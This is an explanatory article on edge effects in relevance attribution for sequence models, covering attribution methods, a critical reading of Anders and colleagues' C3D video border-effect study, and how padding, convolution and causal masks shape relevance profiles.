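# Edge effects in relevance attribution for sequence models

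## Windows, relevance scores and the three possible sources of an edge effect

A sequence model takes ordered data, such as video frames, sensor readings or the words of a text, and computes an output, such as a class label, a forecast or the next word. Most sequence models are now neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units. The weights connecting these units are learned from examples, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from them. Attribution methods give each part of the input a score, called its relevance, for its contribution to one output. When researchers average these scores over many inputs, they often find an edge effect, meaning that relevance is unusually high or low at the beginning or end of the input. The effect may come from the data, the network or the arithmetic of the attribution method. An engineer who mistakes an artefact of the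 method for a property of the network will try to fix the network when the problem is in the method.

### Windows and what they hide

A ten-minute video at 25 frames per second has 15,000 frames. Memory and computing time grow with every frame, so engineers usually cut the recording into short stretches, called windows or clips, and train on those. In *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) studied a sports classifier with a window of 16 frames, about two thirds of a second at that rate. They note that short windows give the network fewer input variables, so training can run through more iterations. But this approach assumes that the label of the whole video also fits any short piece of it, which is often untrue. A clip from a video labelled "tumbling" may show somebody walking towards a trampoline. The same problem arises with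 sensor records and, with far longer windows, with the text that a language model reads as tokens (words or pieces of words).

The model receives no input from before the first position or after the last. If a gymnast is already in mid-air in frame 1, the input doesn't include the run-up. A frame at the edge also has neighbours on only one side, which matters in networks that combine neighbouring frames. Both are reasons to expect edge effects before computing any scores. Anders and colleagues found more relevance at both ends of the clip than in its middle, and they interpret this "border effect" as compensation for the missing context.

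### How the methods compute relevance

$S(x)$ is the output being explained, such as the score for "tumbling", and $x_i$ is one input value, such as the brightness of one pixel in one frame.

Gradient sensitivity scores each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel of an image by $|\partial S/\partial x_i|$; other work squares the derivative. Both scores measure influence, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and they can miss a contribution entirely. For example, suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, although $x$ produced the whole output.

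Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the input value, $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain how this differs from the derivative alone with a formula for future capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds more capital in the second investment. But with 1,000 euros in the first and 10 in the second, the products are 1,050 and 100, so most of the capital comes from the first.

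Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that these scores add up to $S(x)-S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. The average along the path also includes the contribution that a single derivative misses in the flat function above.

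Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, unit $i$, with activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ik}$ to unit $k$ in the next layer, receives

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

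Under the conservation rule, each unit passes on exactly the relevance it receives, so the total is the same in every layer: $\sum_i R_i = S(x)$. A negative score counts as evidence against the class. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) derives rules of this kind by approximating each unit with a first-order Taylor expansion. Its rule for hidden layers uses only the positive weights, so relevance is conserved and never negative.

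Class activation maps apply to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the input. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes networks that average each of the last filter outputs $f_k$ over the image, then add up the averages with weights $w_k$ to get the class score. The map's value at each location is the same weighted sum without the averaging, $\sum_k w_k f_k$, and the map is then stretched to the size of the input. On a time axis, this stretching spreads each coarse value over several frames.

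Attention rollout is a method for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer layer updates the state at each token by mixing in the states of other tokens, with attention weights that sum to one. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, compute rollout by replacing each layer's attention matrix $W$ with $0.5W+0.5I$ and multiplying the resulting matrices across all layers. The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of its own state that a token keeps. The product of these matrices omits much of the network, including the value projections (the content that attention carries from token to token) and the feed-forward layers. For this reason, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, use rollout only as a diagnostic of attention and do not claim that it is a faithful attribution.

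Perturbation methods change the input and watch the output. Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to images, covers one part at a time and records the drop, $S(x)-S(x \text{ without } i)$. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random sets of parts many times over and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original; the coefficients are the scores. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on Shapley values from game theory, lets $n$ parts join one after another and averages the change that part $i$ brings over all possible orders:

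$$R_i = \sum_{Q \not\ni i} \frac{|Q|!\,(n-|Q|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(Q\cup\{i\})-v(Q)\big]$$

Here $v(Q)$ is the expected output when only the parts in $Q$ are known. The scores sum to the output minus its average value.

For time series, a newer family of attribution methods models the dependence between time steps. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that some of these methods fail when successive values are similar, because they cannot separate an early reading's direct effect from its effect through a later reading. They can then credit the wrong time step.

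### From pixel scores to a profile over time

A video method yields a score for every pixel $p$ in every frame $t$. Anders and colleagues add them up within each frame, $R_t=\sum_p R_{p,t}$, and divide by the total, $P_t = R_t/\sum_t R_t$. The result is the relevance share of frame $t$. Here is a window of four frames with two pixels each:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
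| Pixel a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pixel b | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Frame relevance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevance share | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Uniform reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The uniform reference is the profile in which each of $T$ positions gets $1/T$ of the relevance. A departure from it in one window means little, since the informative part of that window may have been at the ends. If relevance is still concentrated at the ends when averaged over thousands of windows, there is an edge effect. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, use a uniform distribution to represent the absence of bias, but only where the experimenter controls the data. In ordinary text, the words that indicate the class are not evenly spread, so a fair reference would not be uniform.

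Shares are easy to interpret when all scores are positive, but not when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Suppose the frame scores are 0.8, −0.5, −0.6 and 0.4. They total 0.1, so the shares are 8, −5, −6 and 4, and frame 1 supplies 800 per cent of the relevance. If the last score were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the total would be −0.1 and every share would change sign. In an average over many windows, the few with totals near zero would outweigh the rest.

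Absolute values fix this but discard the distinction between evidence for and against the class. The order of operations then matters too, because a frame with pixel scores of +0.5 and −0.5 gets a total of 0 if one sums first and 1.0 if one takes absolute values first. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the problem by producing no negative scores, which amounts to assuming that no evidence counts against the class. Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption failed on their tasks. Instead of computing shares, one can also count how often each position receives the top score, as Kamp and colleagues do.

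### Data, model or method

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Headers are at the top of a message, so a plot of relevance by position would peak at the start. The classifier used word counts and had no information about position, so this peak would come entirely from the data.

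A model that halves the weight of the past at every step computes $S = x_4 + \tfrac12 x_3 + \tfrac14 x_2 + \tfrac18 x_1$. If all four frames are identical, the last one still contributes 0.53 of the output and the first only 0.07. An explanation that assigns relevance in these proportions is correct, because the model itself weights the frames this way. The weighting is built into the formula here, but other networks may acquire it in training.

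Edge effects are harder to judge in real language models. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) slides a ten-word window along each text one word at a time, so that every word under study appears in every position. Relevance still peaks at the latest words, more so in deeper layers, and early layers show a local rise at the first positions. The choice of words cannot explain this pattern. But the last position is also next to the word the model has to predict, and adjacent words tend to be good clues, so some of the peak may come from language itself. The pattern also depends on which output is being explained. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), relevance for next-word prediction concentrates on the most recent words, while relevance for the same models' match with human brain recordings spreads over a wider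 stretch of text.

An attribution method can favour an edge whatever the model does. Montavon and colleagues give an extreme example, a rule that assigns the whole output to the first pixel of every image. The rule satisfies conservation and never gives negative scores, so those two properties do not prevent an edge effect. Gradient times input can produce a less obvious one because it multiplies the gradient by the input value. If a video fades in from black and black has the value zero, the opening frames get zero relevance, even if the network relies on the fade.

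The same thing can happen in attention rollout, a method people use. Most language models have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose each of four tokens spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can reach. After two layers, rollout from the last token gives the four tokens shares of 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, in order. After six layers, the shares are 0.67, 0.19, 0.08 and 0.06. If the first token's value projection is zero in every layer, attention carries none of its content to other tokens, but rollout still gives it a share of 0.67 after six layers. Abnar and Zuidema warned that a causal mask would bias their method towards initial tokens unless users first correct for how many tokens each position can reach.

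But the bias doesn't always fall on the start. *AtMan* (2023) reports large artefacts at the last two image patches when rollout is applied to a generative model. The causal mask is a suspected cause. The construction also doesn't determine the whole profile. Working with transformers for tabular data, Biccari and colleagues prove that all rows of the product matrix lie close to one common profile when the matrix mixes strongly enough, but this profile differed between the trained and untrained networks they compared.

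An edge effect is an error in the explanation only if it comes from the method. Such an error makes the explanation less faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and argues that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. The newsgroup explanation is implausible but, as far as anyone can tell, faithful, so looking strange is no argument against a profile.

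In some cases, whether relevance at an edge is an error depends on the question being asked. When Montavon and colleagues applied gradient sensitivity to images of handwritten digits, a considerable amount of relevance fell on the image border, which is blank. Changing those pixels would indeed change the model's score, but it would be wrong to conclude that the border helped identify the digit.

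A profile alone does not show whether an edge effect comes from the data, the model or the attribution method. The shares in the table, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, could come from a linear model with equal weights and frame values of 4, 1, 1 and 4, or from one with weights of 4, 1, 1 and 4 and identical frames. The weights and frames could also both be even, with the method multiplying by 4, 1, 1 and 4 before it normalises. In this linear example, the plain gradient would separate the data from the model because it returns the weights. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the input, so it no longer separates the two. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of distinguished artefacts of altered data from a misbehaving model or a misbehaving method.

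Axioms help a little to identify the source of an edge effect. Integrated gradients gives equal scores to inputs that can be swapped without changing the function's output, provided their values and baselines match. It must therefore return the uniform reference for a window of identical frames if the network ignores position, but few networks of interest do. Comparing methods is more informative. Kamp and colleagues argue that if the model were the only source, every method would show the same bias on the same trained network, and in their experiments the methods differ. They attribute the bias jointly to the method, the model and the random seed used in training.

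This also limits what a benchmark can show. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) compares ten methods on models that recommend videos and films from a user's history. It concludes that the time profiles of the faithful methods reflect the structure of the task rather than a recency bias. That is good evidence that the data are a source of the edge effect, provided the benchmark identified the faithful methods correctly.

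To tell the possible sources apart, researchers have to hold some of them fixed. Comparing profiles from a trained network and an untrained copy shows how much of the pattern arises in training. Derivations give the profile that convolution, recurrence or a causal mask produces before training. Noise clips contain no event at any time, so a peak in their average profile cannot come from the content. With random labels, no position carries information about the class, so if a method still scores one position higher, the method or the network is biased. Planting a signal at a known time tests whether a method finds it. Removal tests take out the high-scoring frames or tokens and check whether the output changes.

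## Relevance by frame in a trained video classifier

Anders and colleagues measured the border effect over 1,000 sports videos in 2018 and got similar results with two attribution methods. The methods gave different results for a smaller "lookahead effect", in which relevance rises towards the end of the clip. The researchers interpret both effects as attempts by the network to look beyond the frames it receives. Their measurement of the border effect is fairly solid, but their experiments support this interpretation less well.

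### The network and its clips

Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) introduced the classifier, C3D, in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*. Its filters slide over time as well as over height and width. Each filter covers three by three pixels in three successive frames, so its output can depend on movement. The network has eight layers of these filters and five pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small block. The first pooling layer keeps all 16 time steps, and the other four reduce them to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Two fully connected layers then turn this pooled state, the readout, into class scores.

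A filter centred on frame 1 also covers the position before it, where there is no frame. Networks usually fill this gap with zeros, which is called padding. Tran and colleagues describe padding in both time and space for the smaller networks they used to choose C3D's design. C3D couldn't work without padding in time, because each filter layer would shorten the time axis by two. Only one time step would remain after the third pooling layer, with four filter layers still to come.

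The training data, Sports-1M, consist of about 1.1 million YouTube videos in 487 classes. Tran and colleagues cut five two-second clips at random from every training video and took 16-frame inputs from those clips. *Understanding Patch-Based Learning of Video Data by Explaining Predictions* (Anders, Montavon and colleagues, 2019), a book chapter on the same work, mentions these "random offsets" in its abstract. The abstract otherwise describes the border effect and the role of the frame spacing much as the 2018 abstract does.

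Because the clips start at random offsets, a somersault is as likely to be in frame 8 as in frame 1, so the timing of events does not explain the edge effect. Smooth movement could still contribute to it. When a runner crosses the picture, she is furthest left in the first frame and furthest right in the last, wherever the clip begins. The end frames therefore differ most from the rest, and they may contain more information about the movement than the frames between them.

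For each test video, Anders and colleagues explained the predicted class with deep Taylor decomposition. The first filter layer needs a special rule because pixel values have a known range, from $l_i$ to $h_i$. Pixel $i$ receives relevance from unit $j$ in proportion to

$$a_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$$

where $w_{ij}^+$ and $w_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. A black pixel, with $a_i=l_i$, can therefore still receive relevance through its negative weights. So, unlike gradient times input, the rule doesn't automatically give zero to black opening frames.

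For comparison, they computed gradient sensitivity with squared derivatives. The squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient rather than to the class score, so a frame's share of sensitivity is its share of the influence on the score, not the share of the score it contributes.

In a clip of the class "Tumbling", deep Taylor relevance fell on the gymnast's hands, especially where they touched the trampoline, and not on the trees in the background. That is a plausible explanation of a correct prediction, but the network was often wrong. It misclassified three of the four other clips that Anders and colleagues show, including a dog-sled race that it labelled as gridiron football, and the right class was among its top five for only about 60 per cent of clips. If the 1,000 videos in the sample are typical, at least 40 per cent of the relevance profiles are for wrong predictions.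 Anders and colleagues do not separate these from the rest, so it is unclear whether the border effect is equally strong when the network is right.

### Two coefficients for one profile

To measure the border effect, Anders and colleagues take the relevance share $P_t$ of each frame, average it over the videos, and fit a parabola by least squares:

$$q(t) = B\,t^2 + C\,t + D$$

A positive $B$ means the profile curves upwards at the ends, and a negative $B$ means it bulges in the middle. For the lookahead effect, they fit a straight line, $l(t) = L\,t + A$, to the same averages. A positive $L$ means relevance rises over the clip. The table gives all their coefficients, along with fitted shares calculated from $B$, $C$ and $D$ for frames numbered 1 to 16.

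| | Deep Taylor, trained | Sensitivity, trained | Deep Taylor, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ (border) | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | −0.0005 |
| $C$ | −0.0168 | −0.0322 | 0.0082 |
| $D$ | 0.1085 | 0.1661 | 0.0389 |
| $L$ (lookahead) | 0.0007 | −0.0012 | −0.0002 |
| $A$ | 0.0558 | 0.0729 | 0.0640 |
| Fitted share, frame 1 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.047 |
| Fitted share, frame 8 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.073 |
| Fitted share, frame 16 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.042 |
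| Uniform reference | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

For deep Taylor on the trained network, the share of relevance at frame 1 is $0.0010 - 0.0168 + 0.1085 = 0.0927$. At frame 8 it is $0.0640 - 0.1344 + 0.1085 = 0.0381$, and at frame 16 it is $0.2560 - 0.2688 + 0.1085 = 0.0957$. An end frame receives about one and a half times its uniform share, and a middle frame receives about 60 per cent of it. The contrast is sharper with sensitivity, which gives frame 1 more than five times the share of frame 8.

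The sixteen fitted deep Taylor shares add up to 0.95 instead of 1 because the published coefficients are rounded to four decimal places and $t^2$ reaches 256. Rounding $B$ alone can move the share at frame 16 by 0.013 in either direction. The straight-line fit gives a more precise value of $B$, since least squares over frames 1 to 16 implies $L = C + 17B$. With $L = 0.0007$, the unrounded $B$ must be close to 0.00103, which raises the share at frame 16 to about 0.103 and leaves frame 1 at 0.093. The corrected shares still form a clear U shape, and the last frame's lead over the first is more evident.

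$B$ describes the curvature of the whole profile, so it can be positive when only one end is high. If frame 1 alone had a share of 0.215 and the other fifteen frames had 0.052 each, $B$ would also be 0.0010. But $L$ would be about −0.0036, far from the measured values, so one has to read the coefficients together. One also can't compare $B$ between networks with different window lengths, because stretching the same profile over 32 frames would make $B$ eight times smaller.

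Anders and colleagues plot the individual profiles behind the average but give no error bars for $B$ or $L$. The missing error bars matter little for the border effect, which is large and appears with both methods, but they matter more for the lookahead effect, where the fitted line rises by only 0.01 from the first frame to the last.

### What training changes

The same method gives an untrained copy of C3D the opposite profile. Frames 1 and 16 receive 0.047 and 0.042, and frame 8 receives 0.073. Anders and colleagues attribute the higher relevance in the middle to the greater number of paths through the layers that connect the middle frames to the output. Judging by the fitted curves, training roughly doubles the share at each end and halves it in the middle.

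The untrained network has the same filter sizes, pooling layers and padding as the trained one, and deep Taylor decomposition follows the same rules in both. If any of these produced high relevance at the ends regardless of the weights, the untrained network would show it too, but it does not. Anders and colleagues conclude that the border effect is not due to the architecture.

That is true of the architecture alone, but a trained network could still use something the architecture provides. Zeros beyond the ends of the clip may have little effect when the weights are random but much more once the filters have learned to detect change. The control also covers only one of the two methods, because Anders and colleagues don't report sensitivity for the untrained network. The table therefore doesn't show how much of sensitivity's larger $B$ comes from training.

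### The lookahead effect and the opening seconds

The lookahead effect depends on the attribution method. Deep Taylor gives $L = +0.0007$, so the fitted line rises from 0.057 at frame 1 to 0.067 at frame 16. Sensitivity analysis gives $L = -0.0012$, and the line falls from 0.072 to 0.054. Sensitivity analysis alone would therefore have shown a shortage of relevance at the end of the clip, larger than the excess that the lookahead effect is named for.

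Anders and colleagues suspected that deep Taylor's upward slope came from the way videos begin. Many open with a title or credits, which contain little information about the sport, so relevance would be higher on the later frames. To test this, they placed the window at the start of each video and moved it forward 8 frames at a time, up to an offset of 256. $L$ was high at offsets 0, 8 and 16, then dropped to a low and steady level. This is good evidence that most of the slope comes from the data, because a bias built into the network or the method would have appeared at every offset.

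The title screen is a less certain cause. The three windows with a high $L$ cover the first 32 frames, or 1.3 seconds at 25 frames per second. A title that stays up for three seconds would fill all three windows, so it would not explain why their last frames receive more relevance. If the title caused the slope, the slope should appear later, in windows where the title changes to the action. Blank frames or a quick fade from black at the start of the recording would fit the timing better.

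The experiment also casts doubt on Anders and colleagues' account of the effect, in which the network has learned to ignore its first few input frames. Clips from random offsets rarely include the opening of a video. A simpler account is that blank frames receive little relevance wherever they are. One could test this by putting the blank frames at the end of the clip, which should reverse the slope.

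None of this explains why the slopes differ in sign, since the opening frames are the same for both methods. The two methods may be measuring different things. A blank frame can contribute almost nothing to the score even though a small change to it would alter the score a lot, as with the blank borders of the handwritten digits. If so, both slopes are correct, and the network has no single preference for early or late frames. An older observation by Tran and colleagues fits the sensitivity result better. They projected C3D's strongest internal activations back onto the video and noticed that the features captured appearance in the first few frames and then followed the moving parts. But they were looking at selected clips and at individual features rather than class scores.

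### Changing the spacing between frames

If the border effect makes up for missing context, a clip that covers more time should show a weaker effect. Anders and colleagues tested this by changing the step size, the spacing between the frames they fed to the network, without retraining it. They began with a step of 1/16, which repeats one frame sixteen times, and doubled it until they reached 32. A step of 1/8 gives two different frames, each repeated eight times. A step of 1 gives the ordinary clip used in training. At a step of 32, the sixteen frames span 481 frames of video, or about 19 seconds.

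The border effect was strong at small steps and became weaker as the step grew. Anders and colleagues took this as confirmation.

They then measured accuracy at each step, counting a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. Accuracy was low for the repeated frames, peaked at a step of 2 and then fell. The peak was about one percentage point above the 60 per cent accuracy on the ordinary clip. Anders and colleagues point out that this improvement requires no change to the network.

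The improvement is small, though. If the accuracy figures come from the same 1,000 videos, one percentage point is ten more correctly classified clips. Changing the step fixes some errors and introduces others, so a net gain of ten could be due to chance. Step 2 is also the best of ten settings, apparently chosen on the same videos used to measure its accuracy, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. Testing on new videos would show whether the improvement is real.

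Even if the gain is real, it has no clear connection with the border effect. $B$ keeps falling as the step grows, but accuracy gets worse beyond a step of 2, so weakening the border effect is not what improves the predictions. Accuracy probably rises at first because 31 frames of video show more of the action than 16 do, then falls once the jumps between frames differ too much from those in the training data.

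### Is the network looking beyond its window?

"Looking beyond" the clip can only be a figure of speech for a network with fixed weights. It must mean that training favored weights that draw on the end frames, because those frames hold the best clues to what happened just before or after the clip. For example, a ball entering the picture in frame 1 shows where the throw came from. Such weights would produce a border effect in ordinary clips.

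The repeated frame is the most informative case. All sixteen positions hold the same picture, so no event, title or change of scene can make the ends more relevant than the middle. $B$ was still high for these clips, so the excess at their ends must come from the network, the attribution method or both. The result also rules out, for still clips, the explanation that end frames matter because they differ most from the others.

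But padding would produce the same result on the frozen clip, so the result does not distinguish between padding and the explanation that Anders and colleagues prefer. Take a filter that subtracts the previous frame from the next one, with weights −1, 0 and 1. If a pixel has the value 5 throughout a still clip, the filter's output is zero everywhere in the middle. At frame 1, the previous frame is padding with the value 0, so the output is 5 − 0 = 5. The mirror-image filter, with weights 1, 0 and −1, gives 5 at frame 16, the last frame. These filters therefore respond to the ends of a still clip as they would to movement. If the class score depends on such filters, an attribution method will assign relevance to frames at or next to the ends.

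Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, worried about a similar effect when explaining one frame at a time with a network of the same design. They filled the clip with copies of the frame, because black frames would have introduced "false temporal information" through the sudden change. This solves the problem at the input, but the padding inside the network's layers remains.

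The padding explanation also predicts the result of the step-size experiment. As the spacing grows, successive frames differ more, so movement filters also respond in the middle of the clip and the ends lose their advantage. $B$ would therefore fall even if missing context played no role. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary clip shown by Anders and colleagues, a demolition derby with barely any motion, where the border frames stand out more than in other samples. They cite the clip in support of their own account, but it is consistent with both explanations.

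Training networks with a different kind of padding could distinguish between the two accounts. If each layer repeated its first and last time steps instead of adding zeros, a still clip would contain no movement anywhere. If the border effect then disappeared, it would have come from the zeros, whereas an effect that remained would suggest that the learned weights draw on the end frames. Anders and colleagues didn't try this, nor did they blank out individual frames to see whether the class score depends on frame 1 more than on frame 8.

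It is unclear how much one should infer from a clip that contains a single picture, because C3D was not trained on such clips and handles them badly. In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) replaced each clip with copies of one of its frames. The network's accuracy fell from 79 to 54 per cent on UCF101, a collection of short videos of 101 human actions, and from 47 to 31 per cent on Kinetics, a larger collection with 400 classes.

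Huang and colleagues trained a second network to generate plausible movement from a single frame, and used C3D's confidence to choose the frame. The gap shrank from 25 points to 6 on UCF101 and from 15 to 5 on Kinetics, even though the input contained none of the clip's real motion. They conclude that most of the original loss on UCF101 came from the unfamiliar kind of input rather than the missing motion.

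The predictions change too. When Hiley and colleagues froze four different frames of a man doing pull-ups, the network classified them as wall push-ups, a golf swing and, twice, the weightlifting move "clean and jerk". If each explanation follows the predicted class, the profiles at steps of 1/16 and 1 are often for different classes. The still clips therefore show that C3D can produce a border effect without any contribution from the content, but not that the same mechanism operates in ordinary clips, where the effect is weaker and the input is the kind the network was trained on.

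### Profiles in other action models

Anders and colleagues studied one architecture and one dataset. A few later papers report relevance by frame position, and not all of them show the border effect.

The work closest to a replication is by Hiley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a C3D network on UCF101 and used a version of deep Taylor decomposition. In the pull-up clip, frames 1 and 16 were "much more heavily red", meaning more relevant, than the two middle frames shown. They then subtracted the relevance that each frame received when frozen, to isolate the part due to motion. The remainder was again concentrated in the first and last frames. They suggest that these frames catch the highest and lowest points of the exercise, where the movement reverses. They may be right, but in this clip the reversals coincide with the ends of the window, and the border effect predicts high relevance there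 for any exercise. A clip that started halfway through the pull-up would have distinguished between the two explanations.

*Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) computes Shapley values for whole frames. Its main model, the Temporal Relational Network (TRN), extracts features from each frame separately and then combines them, so it has no filters that run past the end of the clip. Price and Damen trained a version of the model for each number of frames from one to eight, so they did not have to replace a missing frame with a copy of another, which they warn can cause uncharacteristic responses.

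The dataset was Something-Something, a collection of short videos of people handling objects, with classes such as "Plugging something into something". For TRN, the first and last frames often had the most impact, whether helpful or harmful, but the middle frames had higher values on average. This can happen if an end frame helps a lot in some videos and hurts in others, so that much of its effect cancels out in the average. Counting the most influential frames would therefore suggest an edge effect in this model, while fitting the parabola of Anders and colleagues would probably give a negative $B$.

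The averages also hide large differences between classes. For "Plugging something into something", the late frames mattered most, because they rule out the similar class in which the person pulls the plug straight out again. For two objects moving away from each other, the early frames mattered most. Neither pattern shows whether the model generally favors one end.

In *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022) come closest to testing the missing-context explanation. They applied a form of LRP to two types of network, mainly using 8 to 32 frames spaced evenly over the entire video, which left almost no context outside the input window. The frames at the beginning and end still contributed more on Kinetics, while the middle frames contributed more on Something-Something. One of the two types, I3D, has three-dimensional filters like C3D, and its relevance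 profile changed with the dataset, so neither its architecture nor its padding alone can determine the profile's shape. The border effect on Kinetics fits poorly with the account of Anders and colleagues, which predicts that the effect should fade when the clip covers the whole video.

The appendix of the same paper contradicts this. It compares evenly spaced frames with consecutive ones on Kinetics, but it attributes both an edge-heavy and a middle-heavy profile to the evenly spaced frames, so one of the two attributions must be a mistake. Fan and colleagues explain the edge-heavy profile by noting that the first and last of a run of consecutive frames tend to differ most, so that profile probably belongs to the consecutive frames. If so, even spacing moves relevance towards the middle, as larger steps did in C3D, and the result supports Anders and colleagues after all.

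## What convolution and recurrence alone do to relevance at the edges

Even before training, convolutional and recurrent networks give more weight to some positions in the input window than others. A convolutional network that sums its outputs over time gives less weight to both ends of the window. A recurrent network that predicts from its last state gives the most weight to the latest steps. One can work out both position priors by hand and compare a trained network against them. The untrained C3D network of Anders and colleagues has less relevance at both ends, which roughly matches the convolutional prior.

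### Counting routes through a convolutional network

In an example window of 16 frames with one number per frame, a filter of width 3 replaces each number with the sum of itself and its two neighbours. Zero padding stands in for the missing neighbours at the ends, and the readout adds up the 16 results. Frame 8 contributes to three of them, at positions 7, 8 and 9. Frame 1 contributes only to positions 1 and 2, so it has two routes to the readout instead of three.

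Now add a second layer of the same kind. From frame 1, a route can go to position 1, which has two routes onward, or to position 2, which has three. That makes 5. Frame 2 can reach positions 1, 2 and 3, which gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, and every frame further in has 9:

$$5,\ 8,\ 9,\ 9,\ \dots,\ 9,\ 9,\ 8,\ 5$$

Because every weight is 1, these counts are also the derivatives of the output. They add up to 134, so frame 1 has a share of 0.037 and a middle frame has 0.067. If all frames had equal shares, each would have 0.0625.

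At each layer, a route moves back one frame, stays where it is, or moves forward one frame, and it is lost if it leaves the window. Each added layer gives it another chance to leave. After eight layers without pooling, frame 1 has 2,123 of its 6,561 possible routes left, about a third.

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) counted routes in this way for image networks, by setting all weights to 1 and computing the derivative. The results, which they call foveation maps, depend heavily on the padding. With no padding, the two-layer counts become 1, 3, 6, 8, 9 and so on, and frame 1 has a share of 0.009. If each layer repeats its first and last time steps instead of adding zeros, every frame has exactly 9 routes and the shortage disappears. Changing C3D's padding to explain its border effect would also change the untrained profile, so each kind of padding needs its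 own untrained control.

Padding can also make the default relevance lopsided. Many networks shorten the time axis with a filter of width 3 that moves two positions at a time. On 16 frames with a zero added at each end, the filter uses the zero at the start but never reaches the one at the end. It covers successive frames once, twice, once, twice and so on, except that it covers the last frame once instead of twice. With 17 frames, the coverage would be symmetrical. Alsallakh and colleagues found the same mismatch in standard image classifiers, where it also skewed the learned filters. Enlarging the images from 224 to 225 pixels a side and retraining raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in all five networks they tried.

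Causal convolution lets each position use only the present and the past. *MoViNets* (2021) describes how to do this by moving all the padding to the start. With two such layers of kernel size 3 and a summed readout, the number of paths from each frame to the output is 9 for most of the window, then 8, 6, 3 and 1 for the last four frames. The last frame has a ninth as many paths as the first because no later positions remain to use it. A readout that uses only the final position instead favors the end of the window, with 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths from the last five frames and none from earlier ones.

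### From one output unit to a whole profile

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked how strongly a single output unit depends on each input within its reach. With equal weights, the influence approaches a bell curve as layers are added. For $n$ layers of width $k$, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

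With eight layers of width 3, the influence of input frames on a unit has a standard deviation of 2.3 frames, although the unit's receptive field spans 17. The receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers $n$, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so a deeper network uses a smaller fraction of its receptive field. Luo and colleagues call the part with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. In their simulations, its size grew as $n^{0.56}$, close to the predicted $n^{0.5}$.

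A readout that sums over time adds up one bell-shaped relevance curve for each position. In the middle of a long window, the curves overlap and their total is flat. Near an end, the total is lower because the curves that would be centred outside the window are missing. This drop extends inward by about the width of one curve.

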